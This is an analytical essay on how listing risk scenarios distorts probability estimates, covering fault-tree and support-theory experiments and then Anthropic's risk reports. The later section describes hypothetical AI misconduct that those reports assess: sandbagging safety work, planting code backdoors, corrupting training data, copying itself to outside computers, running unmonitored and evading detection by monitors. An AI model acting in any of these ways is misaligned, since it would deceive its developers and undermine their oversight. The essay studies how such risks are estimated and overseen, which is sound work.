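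But they might also raise their estimates for the scenarios they can see, as the students did. The total could then still be 2%, but attributed to the wrong hazards. A company that divided its safety budget in proportion to these estimates would spend too much on the listed scenarios and almost nothing on the others.

A second study provides some evidence on which of these happens. The researchers asked people how likely a starting failure was from all causes together, and those who had seen a pruned tree judged it less likely than those who had seen the full one. Leaving branches out seems to have lowered the total, so any rise in the estimates for the named branches did not make up for the loss. This result bears most directly on a safety case.

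How far the effect carries over to AI is uncertain. Most drivers remember something of how often their car has broken down, which limits how much a diagram can influence them. Nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes, so a list of hazards might well have more influence there. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) fits this guess. It found that partition dependence, the tendency to assign probabilities closer to equal across whatever categories are shown, weakens as people know more about the subject. Even leading experts in decision analysis were prone to it.

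### Why the residual category gets too little

Fischhoff and colleagues summed up their result as "out of sight, out of mind". People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A cause that isn't listed is harder to think of, so it adds little to the estimate for "all other problems". Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, tested people in the hospitality industry on the reasons a restaurant might fail, found the same shortfall in "all other problems", and attributed it to availability.

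People may also take the list itself as evidence. Someone who draws a diagram of why cars don't start would normally include the main reasons, so readers can sensibly assume that anything left out is minor. The 1978 instructions encouraged this assumption. They told participants with a pruned tree that it showed three "major deficiencies" that stop a car from starting, although the researchers had simply removed causes that other people blamed for 39% or 53% of delays. The instructions also said that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". If this explanation is right, the participants reasoned well from a misleading document, and a regulator who trusts a developer's hazard list would be doing the same.

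Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, argued that removing some categories changes the meaning of those that remain. A corroded cable between the battery and the starter motor could count as a battery problem or a starting problem. If the starting branch is removed, people may file the cable under "battery" instead of "all other problems". On this account, people still remember the fault but classify it differently, so the total could be sound.

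This account predicts that the branches closest in meaning to the missing ones will gain the most. The 1978 figures give it mixed support. In the first pruned tree, laypeople's estimates rose by nearly the same factor for the battery (1.64) and the fuel system (1.60). The account predicts a much larger rise for the battery, because the missing starting and ignition faults were largely electrical. The second pruned tree, which had no battery branch, fits better. Estimates for ignition rose by a factor of 2.4 and those for mischief by only 1.4, and a driver with a flat battery might well blame the ignition but would be unlikely to suspect vandalism. These comparisons involve fewer than 30 people per pruned tree, too few to settle the matter.

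Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations together. They varied the credibility of the list's cover story to see whether people were trusting the list. They also watched people come up with causes of a fault, which isolates availability, and separately had people sort causes into categories, which reveals ambiguity. They found that availability was a broad threat to the estimates, and that ambiguous categories made the estimates worse whenever the tree's designers couldn't remove the ambiguity. Participants had clear ideas about what makes a fault tree credible, but Russo and Kolzow could trace none of the shortfall to credibility.

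That is fairly strong evidence against the second explanation, at least in the laboratory. Misplaced trust could still contribute in practice, because a safety case signed by a company's executives may carry more authority than an experiment's cover story. The three explanations may also be incomplete, as *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* concludes that they cannot fully account for partition dependence. Partition dependence would itself give the residual category too little probability. With three named branches and one for everything else, an equal share is only 25%, well below the 47% or 61% that the category should have received in the pruned trees.

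The explanations call for different precautions. If the cause is availability, a note that the list is incomplete won't help much, since the 1978 instructions already contained one. Assessors would need to think of unlisted causes before estimating the residual category. If the cause is ambiguity, they need definitions that state where borderline cases go. For AI, a definition might specify whether an employee who uses a model to steal its own weights counts as insider theft or as misuse of the model.

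### Omission or inflation

A short list of hazards leaves risk hidden in the residual category. Naming more of what is in that category can help, but the split-branch experiment suggests that causes may gain weight when they get lines of their own, so a long list may give too much weight to the causes it names.

The pruning experiment can't show whether people underestimate causes that are left out more than they overestimate causes that are listed. Laypeople attributed 39 of every 100 delays to starting, ignition and mischief when those causes had their own branches. With those branches removed, the three causes and every other unlisted cause together got 14. Fischhoff and colleagues treated the full tree as the standard and concluded that people neglect what is missing. The same numbers could also mean that naming the three causes made them look too important. Both errors could have contributed,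 and only repair records could show how much each did.

Estimates of deaths can be checked against records. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which people learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. People generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, and the causes they exaggerated most tended to be dramatic. The average estimate was 183 for botulism, which killed about two people a year, and 564 for tornadoes, which killed about 99. For diabetes, which killed almost 39,000, the estimate was about 1,500. The study didn't compare lists of different lengths, so it can't isolate the effect of naming a cause. But it does suggest that people may give far too high an estimate for a rare and vivid hazard when it is listed separately, and AI catastrophe scenarios are usually both rare and vivid.

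Slovic and colleagues also warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Their example is recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Leading researchers raised the remote possibility that new organisms might escape and cause harm. The public praised them at first, but then the debate grew heated and more frightening scenarios got more publicity. The researchers soon regretted raising the subject.

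Some engineering disasters are examples of the opposite error. The designers of the DC-10 airliner didn't realize that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems for the reactor core because their electrical cables ran close together. Slovic and colleagues cite both as cases where experts overlooked a route to disaster. They chose these cases with hindsight, so the cases show that serious omissions happen but not how often.

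An assessor with a good enough record of past failures can check a list of scenarios against it. Slovic and colleagues report that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills, a figure that doesn't depend on anyone's list of causes. If the scenarios for a new dam summed to one in 100,000, its engineers would have to explain why it was so much safer than others or admit that the list was probably missing something. If the scenarios summed to one in ten, the total would more likely be inflated. AI developers have no such record for catastrophic harm, so they can't use one to judge how much probability to assign to "other pathways", the part of the estimate that people in these experiments most neglected.

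## Support theory and why a hazard described in parts seems likelier

People who fill in a risk register can make the total too large, unlike participants in the main fault-tree experiment, whose total was fixed at 100 delays. Support theory (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) predicts when they will. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning or any other accident" describe the same event, but according to the theory most people will judge the longer description more likely.

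### From evidence to probability

Each description A has a support value, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. As Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, explain, this may come from real data, such as a homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how closely a student fits the stereotype of an engineer. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability that it is A is

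P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Someone who sees three times as much evidence that an employee leaked a file as that an outsider stole it will therefore put the probability of an employee leak at 75%. Asked about outsider theft instead, they will say 25%. The two answers always add up to 100%, because each is one explanation's share of the combined evidence for both. This property is called binary complementarity.

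The theory's other assumption concerns the level of detail. Suppose H is a general label, and H₁ and H₂ divide it into parts that can't both happen. Then

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

Naming the parts (unpacking) can raise support because it reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten, or draws their attention to ones they knew. Judging the parts separately can raise support further. Koehler and colleagues suggest that people form one overall impression of a combined description instead of adding up its components.

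These assumptions explain why separate estimates can sum to more than 100%. Suppose a cyberattack has certainly happened and there are four possible attackers, one of them a criminal group, each with a support of 1. Someone judging the criminal group compares it with the general label "anyone else". If lumping the other three together halves their combined support, "anyone else" gets 1.5 instead of 3, and the criminal group gets 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%, instead of 25%. The same happens for each attacker, so the four estimates sum to 160%. With eight equally supported attackers, they would sum to 178%. With only two, "anyone else" is the other attacker, so nothing is lumped together and the sum is 100%. The theory therefore predicts accurate sums for two alternatives and subadditivity for three or more, meaning that the whole gets less than the sum of its parts.

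### Examples in one question, or one question for each part

Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997) distinguished the two inequalities in the formula. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, call the left one implicit subadditivity and the right one explicit subadditivity. Only implicit subadditivity matters when an assessor reads "attack by criminals on a hospital, a bank or any other target" and gives a single probability. In a risk register, assessors normally give each scenario its own probability and someone then adds them, so both inequalities push the total up.

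The classic experiments on causes of death tested unpacking within one question. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) recounts that people judged death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" more likely than death from natural causes. Rottenstreich and Tversky found the same pattern with a criminal trial. One group judged the probability that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict, and another the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". The second group's median estimate was higher, presumably because some people in the first group forgot that a jury can fail to agree.

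But the effect of unpacking within one question is unreliable. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, point out that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted it in three problems and found it in only two, the trial and a question about homicide. The evidence is more consistent when people estimate each part separately, and some of it comes from people judging matters in their own profession.

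### Physicians

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv the case of a 67-year-old man admitted with a heart attack. Each physician judged one of four outcomes, which together form a partition:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this admission | 14% |
| Survives admission but dies within a year | 26% |
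| Lives one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Sum | 164% |

Every group's average was also higher than the frequency in the medical literature, so the physicians had overestimated the likelihood of whichever outcome they were asked about. The fault-tree experiments had no such records to check estimates against.

Support theory predicts binary complementarity, meaning that estimates for two complementary outcomes sum to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students. Half judged the chance that the patient would survive his stay in hospital, and half the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, a sum of 99%. If people overrated any outcome they were asked about, the sum should have been more than 100%.

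The 99% counts against the idea that people take being asked about an outcome as a hint that it is likely, since both groups of students would have taken the same hint. The physicians in Tel Aviv also knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes.

In an experiment similar to the one with pruned fault trees, Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford to judge the likelihood of possible diagnoses for a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them saw two diagnoses and "none of the above". The rest saw the same two, three more (including appendicitis) and "none of the above". The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, but the second group gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%, though these covered the same possibilities. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% from the first group and 16% from the second. As with the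 mechanics, ignorance can't explain this, since hospital doctors know about appendicitis.

Longer lists can also change decisions. In the last experiment, 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. Both versions said that many diagnoses were possible, but one mentioned only sinusitis, while the other added four serious conditions, such as bleeding around the brain. With the shorter list, 20% of students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% with the longer one. An AI developer's board may respond similarly to a longer list of scenarios, even if nobody computes a total.

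### Search planners

Hill studied search planners, whose job is closer to filling in a risk register. When someone goes missing in a forest, the planners mark out a search area, divide it into segments and give each segment a probability. They also give a probability to the "rest of the world", their residual category. If they set that probability too low, they may spend too long searching the wrong place.

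Hill interviewed 32 men at a search and rescue conference, who had planned about 26 searches on average. He showed them a map with a search area of 29 square kilometers and told them that a deer hunter had gone missing there. They first judged the chances that the hunter was inside or outside the area. Half of them then gave probabilities for five segments of the area, and the other half for five ways he could have left it. Finally, everyone again judged the chances that he was inside or outside the area.

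| | Whole, before | Sum of five parts |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter is inside the search area | 82% | 107% |
| Hunter has left the search area | 19% | 72% |

Of the 32 planners, 25 gave the parts probabilities that summed to more than the probability they gave the whole. Planners who had worked on more searches were about as subadditive as the others.

The planners estimated the whole again after going through the parts, which shows how much they had learned from the exercise. Their estimate for leaving the area rose only from 19% to 22%, so about 3 of the 53 extra percentage points look like learning. The other 50 are inconsistent with the estimate the same planners gave moments later. Only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the whole after dividing it.

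The 72% probably exaggerates the effect, though, because the question was ambiguous. Hill's script mentioned "five different ways that this could have happened" and asked for the probability of each. A planner who read this as "if he left, which way did he go?" would correctly give five numbers that sum to 100%. The sums varied widely, with a standard deviation of 58 points, as they would if planners read the question differently. The same misreading could raise the sum for the segments from 82% to 100%, but not to 107%. With only 16 planners in each group, the last seven points could be due to chance.

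Risk registers can cause the same confusion. A row labelled "model weights stolen by an insider: likelihood" could mean the chance of that theft this year, or the chance that an insider is responsible if a theft happens. If assessors on the same team interpret these labels differently, the sum of their rows is meaningless.

Studies of other professions have also found subadditivity. Hill cites one in which 65% of physicians gave subadditive estimates for the causes of a patient's chest pain, and Koehler and colleagues cite another that found the pattern in options traders.

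### Evidence that fits every scenario

Subadditivity increases when the evidence fits all the scenarios, which Koehler and colleagues call the enhancement effect. They told 115 Stanford students and staff that certain college students were majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course each student had taken. Participants judged how likely each major was. Statistics and Western Civilization are typical courses for a social science major, while French Literature and Modern Physics are not. A separate group of 46 students confirmed this by rating how closely each course related to each major.

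The four probabilities should sum to 100% whatever the course. Only 7 of the 115 participants had totals of 100% or less, and the totals were higher for the typical courses. Knowing that a student took statistics makes every social science look plausible, so people raised all four estimates, even though one can rise only if another falls.

Koehler and colleagues explain this by letting the weight that people give to the alternatives depend on the scenario they are judging:

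w = 1 − b × s(A),

where w is the fraction of the alternatives' combined support that survives when they are lumped together, and b is a positive constant. The stronger the case for A, the less carefully people think through the alternatives. In the earlier example, four attackers each had a support of 1. If b is 0.25, then w is 0.75 and the four estimates sum to 123%. If new evidence doubles the support for every attacker, w falls to 0.5 and the sum rises to 160%, although the evidence favors none of them over the others.

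AI evaluations often produce evidence of this kind. For example, a test might show that a model has become much better at hacking, which would make criminals, states and lone amateurs all more dangerous. That result should raise the estimated chance of an attack, but it shouldn't raise every group's chance of being responsible if one happens. People who estimate those chances separately will probably raise them all.

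### Asking how many instead of how likely

Tversky and Koehler found less subadditivity when people judged how often something happens in a set of cases than when they judged the probability of a single case. This is probably because a person judging a single case considers how well the description fits, while a person counting cases can sort them into categories and notice that each case belongs in only one.

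An experiment that Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe fits this explanation. People who read that Linda is outspoken and socially conscious found more support for "Linda is a journalist" than for "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", although the second must be at least as likely. "Realtor" fits Linda badly, and adding it seems to have made the whole statement fit her less well. The anomaly did not appear when people judged the chance that a randomly selected American had one of these jobs, a question that encourages them to think about numbers of people.

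It might help to ask assessors how many of the next 1,000 model releases would lead to a billion-dollar attack by criminals, instead of how likely this release is to lead to one. But asking for counts probably works best when people have cases to count. Nobody remembers a thousand releases of dangerous models, so assessors might just think of a probability and multiply it by 1,000. Even in familiar subjects, Brenner and Koehler cite several studies in which frequency judgements also added up to too much.

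### Examples that lower an estimate

Unpacking can also make a hazard seem less likely, contrary to the theory. Hadjichristidis and colleagues tested this with 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. For one question, students read about Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and judged how likely it was that she hated "some types of pets". Some students saw that wording, while others saw "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". All three versions describe the same event, because tarantulas and horses are both types of pets.

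Across the seven questions the researchers analysed, the average estimate was practically the same with no example (56.2%) as with a typical one like tarantulas (57.3%). With an atypical example like horses, it fell to 44.6%. This is superadditivity, the opposite of what support theory predicts. Other students memorized the same examples for a minute and then answered the question without them. Their averages were about 55% whichever kind of example they had memorized, so having an atypical example in mind doesn't lower the estimate unless the example is part of what people are judging.

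Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, likewise found that listing typical examples had no effect on estimates, while listing atypical ones lowered them. For instance, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from disease. Sloman and colleagues suggest that people already interpret a general label in terms of its typical members, so listing those members adds nothing. Atypical examples would replace the typical ones, and the estimate would fall if the evidence for the replacements is weaker and rise if it is stronger.

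The variety of the examples can also affect how likely an event seems. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai compared similar examples, such as Warsaw, Budapest and Prague, with varied ones, such as Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. In four experiments with 1,115 people in total, events seemed more likely overall when the examples were varied. Two assessors could therefore describe a hazard at equal length and still estimate different probabilities, if one used more varied examples.

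Binary complementarity also has exceptions. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) found pairs of complementary estimates that sum to less than 100%. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports some pairs that sum to less than 100% and others that sum to more, and proposes an extension of support theory to cover such cases. A safety team that asks only "will the safeguards hold?" may therefore arrive at a different risk of failure from one that asks only "will they fail?", even though there are just two possibilities.

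These results weaken the claim that more detail always makes a hazard seem likelier. But participants in the experiments with pets and diseases gave one probability for the whole description, so the results count only against implicit subadditivity. They don't affect the evidence on separate estimates, such as the physicians' 164%.

### What this predicts for exotic AI scenarios

An unusual scenario should therefore have opposite effects depending on where it appears. Suppose assessors judging the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack are asked about "an attack in which the model hides copies of itself in hospital scanners, or any other catastrophic attack". If they find the scanner scenario far-fetched, they may give a lower probability than they would for "a catastrophic attack", because they are thinking about scanners instead of ordinary ransomware. If the drop were proportionally the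 same as in the pet experiment, an estimate of 2% would become about 1.6%.

If the scanners get their own line in the register, the effect reverses. An estimate can't be negative, so adding even an implausible scenario can only raise the total. If the line for ordinary attacks already covers the scenario and the assessors don't lower that line's estimate to compensate, they also count it twice. Twenty exotic scenarios listed separately could therefore produce a higher total than a single question about all of them, even if including the same twenty as examples in that question would lower the answer.

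Whether a scenario seems exotic depends on the reader. A security engineer may find a stolen password typical and a model that copies itself strange, while a researcher who studies misbehaving models may think the reverse. The strength of the evidence also matters, because an atypical scenario may be well supported. If a company has just seen its model copy itself in a test, naming that scenario should raise the estimate. A developer that wanted a low figure could put strange, weakly supported examples into one broad question and claim to have been thorough.

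The residual category is especially prone to this effect. Assessors often explain "other pathways" with an example or two, and because the obvious scenarios are already listed separately, the remaining examples tend to be unusual. The experiments suggest that such examples could further lower an estimate that people already set too low.

### Language models as judges

Asking an early language model for the estimates would have done little to help an assessor avoid these biases. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled human errors.

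Newer models do better. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites a comparison in which violations occurred in 18.8% of judgements by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 58.5% of judgements by people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that the numbers models attach to opposite words, such as "likely" and "unlikely", come closer to summing to 100% than the numbers people attach to them.

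Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested support theory directly on two systems. Jev, made by the company TypeSafe, answers questions with probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B is an ordinary language model. The researchers gave each of 160 items, such as pairs of sentences, three labels of which exactly one applied, and asked about each label separately. Jev's three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, which is the subadditive pattern, but Qwen's sum did not exceed 1 on average. To test unpacking, they compared "the label is not X" with "the label is either Y or Z". Neither system gave the second version a higher probability.

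That last result is weak evidence that such systems are immune to unpacking. Every question began with a paragraph defining all three labels, so "not X" had no forgotten parts to bring to mind, whereas a label like "any other cause of catastrophe" has many.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which requires the chance of an event to equal the sum of its chances under each possible condition, weighted by how likely each condition is. Two models were coherent to within about two percentage points on average, while three had persistent errors that varied from item to item. In every model, large inconsistencies were a sign of inaccurate answers, so an assessor could use them to find estimates that need rechecking. An error of two points is small for events of middling probability, but it could double a total risk of 2% or reduce it to zero.

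### Very small probabilities

The experiments on people also concern fairly likely events. Hill's planners gave a 19% chance to the hunter leaving the area, and the physicians were dividing 100% among the possibilities. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case sets a limit of one in ten million per year. None of the experiments tested probabilities close to that, and none involved AI hazards or the people who assess them.

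If support theory's assumptions still hold at small probabilities, its formula alone does not shrink the relative distortion as the risk gets smaller. Suppose "no billion-dollar attack this year" has a support of 98 and "an attack" has a support of 2, so the judged risk is 2%. The attack is then divided among four attackers with supports of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 2.8. Each attacker's judged probability is its support divided by roughly 100, because "no attack" has nearly all the support in every comparison. The four estimates sum to about 2.8%, so the total and the support both grow by a factor of 1.4. If the support for every kind of attack were a million times smaller, the factor would still be 1.4.

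People's sense of the evidence may not behave this way for very rare events, and there are reasons to expect a larger distortion. People like round numbers and may be unwilling to write one below a certain size. In the experiment on college majors, the lowest possible answer above zero was 5%. If an assessor never goes below 0.1%, forty negligible scenarios will sum to at least 4%.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller distortion. Much of the physicians' excess probably came from lumping the alternatives together, but for a rare hazard the main alternative is that nothing happens, which needs no unpacking. An assessor may also round a far-fetched scenario down to zero. In the college experiment, the researchers scattered their questions so that participants wouldn't feel obliged to make the answers add up, whereas an assessor filling in a register can see all the lines together and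 may notice that the sum is absurd. That check works well when the sum passes 100%, but much less well when the sum is 3.7% and the true risk is 2%, because both figures look plausible.

Researchers could test this without waiting for an AI disaster. They could ask one group for the chance that a given airline flight crashes and another for the chance of a crash from each of several causes. They could then add up the second group's answers and compare both groups' totals with accident records.

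## How Anthropic's risk reports combine their listed pathways

AI developers have begun to publish hazard lists that end in an overall rating. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several since October 2025. In these reports, it assesses how likely a model is to act on its own, against its developer's wishes, in ways that help bring about a later catastrophe. Each report lists specific scenarios, which Anthropic calls "pathways", and rates the overall risk in words such as "very low". Both the list and the rating have changed over time, so readers can check whether the rating changed when the list did.

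### Four lists and four ratings

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented the first report as practice for duties that the company might later face under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risk. The report itself (Anthropic, 2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 and listed nine pathways. Four involve Anthropic's own research, where the model could underperform on safety work in general (known as sandbagging), undermine particular safety projects, leave hidden flaws in code, or corrupt the data that will train later models. In three others, it could leak company secrets to harm Anthropic, copy itself to outside computers, or run unnoticed on Anthropic's computers. In the last two, it could undermine research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

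Anthropic published three more reports in 2026. The *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February, assessed Claude Opus 4.6. The *Alignment Risk Update*, from April, assessed Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected customers could use. The *Risk Report*, from August, assessed Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that the company calls Model 2.

| Report | Pathways | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 | 9 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
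| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | 8 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026, Mythos Preview | 6 | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026, Mythos 5 and Model 2 | 8 | "low" |

The risk rating did not rise and fall with the number of pathways listed. April had the shortest list but a higher rating than February, and August had as many pathways as February but a rating one word higher. If Anthropic had added up the risks from its pathways, dropping two in April would have lowered the total unless the risks from the other six had grown enough to offset the loss.

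They may well have grown, because each report covers a different model. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned release so far, but also as significantly more capable than earlier models and more often left to work on its own. The series therefore can't show how Anthropic's assessors would have rated one model using two different lists. To learn that, the company would have to give two groups of assessors the same evidence and vary only the list.

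### Why entries came and went

Anthropic dropped leaks from its list of pathways between October and February. In the pilot report, it had called leaks the pathway it was least able to rule out, but also the one furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm, which is a plausible reason for dropping them. Removing the pathway that was hardest to rule out could greatly lower the chance that at least one pathway occurs, but it would hardly change expected harm if leaks seldom lead to catastrophe. The wording of the risk rating barely changed, which fits a rating of expected harm better than a rating of the chance that any pathway occurs.

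In its April report, Anthropic left out the two pathways that take place at other organizations. It reasoned that because Mythos Preview was not on general release, the risk from outside use was too small to need considering. Some customers did have access, so the risk was not zero. Leaving out a small term is normal practice in engineering, but it means that April's rating covers a narrower event than February's.

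Anthropic restored both pathways in its August report. By then the reason for leaving them out no longer applied, because Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (2026) describes Fable 5 as a general-use version of the same underlying model. Anthropic argued in the report that catastrophic harm from outside use was unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company, and somewhat likely to be mitigated.

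The top event changed as well. In February, Anthropic included harm from a model's "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. In April, it excluded "honest mistakes" but still counted accidental side effects of misaligned actions (roughly, actions that go against the model's intended values). The outcome of concern also changed from "catastrophic" to "significantly harmful", which seems broader. So none of these changes is strictly a refinement, and the four ratings are of slightly different risks.

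### The arguments that cover every pathway

The number of pathways probably matters so little because Anthropic does most of its reasoning before it gets to the list. In the pilot report, it first argued for three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide what it was doing, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It then stated, for each pathway, how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its goals, Anthropic's ability to detect and respond, and anything specific to that pathway.

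The absence of dangerous goals makes nearly every pathway less likely. A model without such goals has little reason to corrupt training data or copy itself to another company's computers. If Anthropic is wrong about the goals, many pathways become more likely at once. Dangerous goals are therefore a common cause, and simply adding the pathways' probabilities would overstate the total risk.

However, the total can exceed the probability of dangerous goals. In February, Anthropic noted that consistent misaligned goals "are not a strict prerequisite for all forms of sabotage". A model might adopt a dangerous goal only in rare situations, or do harm by mistake. Anthropic considered its case against goals that appear only in rare situations somewhat weaker, because that case depends more on which situations it tested.

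A common cause also affects how much confidence the list deserves. If the same finding about goals is what makes all eight pathways look unlikely, the list offers only one reason for comfort, and one mistake could undo it. Anthropic seems aware of this. It wrote in the pilot report that substantially weakening any one of its main supports, such as the lack of dangerous goals or the monitoring, could substantially increase the risk.

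The April report has a more explicit structure. For harm to occur, the model must attempt something harmful and the attempt must succeed. Anthropic assessed the chance of an attempt from its evidence on alignment, and the chance of success from its evidence on monitoring and security. It reached a conclusion on each, applied both to the six pathways, and then gave the overall rating.

Splitting risk into attempt and success makes the argument easier to check, but the two parts are not independent. Anthropic used its tests of covert capabilities, meaning a model's ability to act without being detected, as evidence about both. If Mythos Preview was better at hiding than those tests suggested, Anthropic would have had less reason to trust that the model had no harmful intentions and to expect that monitoring would stop it. An assessor who treats attempt and success as independent would therefore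 underestimate the chance of both happening.

### What several "very low" ratings add up to

Anthropic did not put a number on the risk in the pilot report, explaining that the pathways were not understood well enough for a consensus on "a precise probabilistic estimate". Anthropic's page on its Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) describes the newer risk reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but their overall ratings are still expressed in words.

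The February report comes closest to defining those words, with two examples. Anthropic would consider this kind of harm "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing it. It would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. In April, Anthropic kept the first example but changed the second to say only that the impact "would be higher". Real models fall between these two examples, neither of which marks the point where "very low" becomes "low".

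Without such a boundary, nobody can work out what the ratings together imply about the total risk. Suppose "very low" means below 1% and "low" means 1% to 5%, and that each of eight pathways has a probability of 0.5%. The total is between 0.5% and 4%, depending on how much the pathways overlap, so it could be either "very low" or "low". If "very low" meant below one in 10,000, even eight pathways that never coincide would total less than 0.08%.

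The splitting problem affects verbal ratings as well as numerical limits on single scenarios. On the same invented scale, a pathway at 4% is "low", but if it is split into eight mutually exclusive pathways at 0.5% each, every one of them is "very low".

Anthropic uses risk terms loosely enough to make this a practical concern. Its pilot report described several threat models as having "similar but low levels of absolute risk" and the overall risk as "very low". Taken literally, this puts the overall risk below the risk from any one of those threat models, which is impossible because the total includes them. Anthropic probably meant "low" as a casual description and "very low" as a considered judgment.

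The system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally described alignment risk as "low" in its executive summary and "very low" in the main text. In June 2026, Anthropic changed the summary to "very low", which suggests that the company sees a difference between the terms. Two months later, the main change that Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported about misalignment risk was a move from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had overlooked the same difference when editing its system card, so it is a weak basis for a headline about rising risk.

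In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. He would have been inclined to say "medium". He also notes that Anthropic later reclassified one of its February risks from "very low" to "low". Because no one has assigned numbers to these words, he and the company could give different ratings to the same probability, or agree on "low" when their estimates differ tenfold.

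The April report's "higher than for previous models" is arguably more informative than "very low." A comparison with earlier models needs no scale, and it commits Anthropic to the claim that risk has risen, which later evidence could contradict.

### How the August 2026 report divides the risk

In August, Anthropic set out how its overall judgement depends on the smaller ones. It wanted to estimate the total expected harm, after safeguards, from misaligned computations in the models it assessed. Anthropic counts a computation as misaligned if it can influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). The definition covers what happens inside the model, so a computation can be misaligned even if the output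 looks harmless.

Anthropic first divides the total into three parts:

Total = covered + uncovered + engineered

The covered part is harm from naturally arising misalignment that acts through one of the eight pathways. The uncovered part, or residual category, is harm from naturally arising misalignment that acts through any other pathway. The engineered part is harm from misalignment that a person or an AI system deliberately introduced.

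The covered part has three terms, one each for known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it shows up across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it needs conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. Anthropic counts unknown misalignment only if it is severe, but it defines "severe" as able to contribute to a priority pathway, so the three terms still account for the whole covered part.

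Each term is a product:

Harm = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

The report's main claims fill in most of these factors, again in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely, with no separate claim about harm | Somewhat likely |
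| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

This division reduces the problem of list length because the eight pathways are no longer terms in the sum. If Anthropic split "code backdoors" into five pathways, the covered part would still have three terms, and their values should not change. Merging pathways would make no difference either. Adding or removing a pathway would move harm between the covered and uncovered parts without changing the total.

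Mowshowitz accepts that these formulas are true but calls them accounting identities and doubts that anyone can measure the terms. That is fair, but the formulas still show that Anthropic makes no separate claim about how bad unknown pervasive misalignment would be. The harm could be enormous, so the first factor has to be very small for the product to stay low. That row therefore depends almost entirely on the argument that such misalignment is very unlikely.

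Four lines of evidence support that argument. Earlier Anthropic models showed no severe pervasive misalignment. When researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the results were not subtle. Anthropic also argues that these models' training was somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment, and that its alignment tests would probably have found it.

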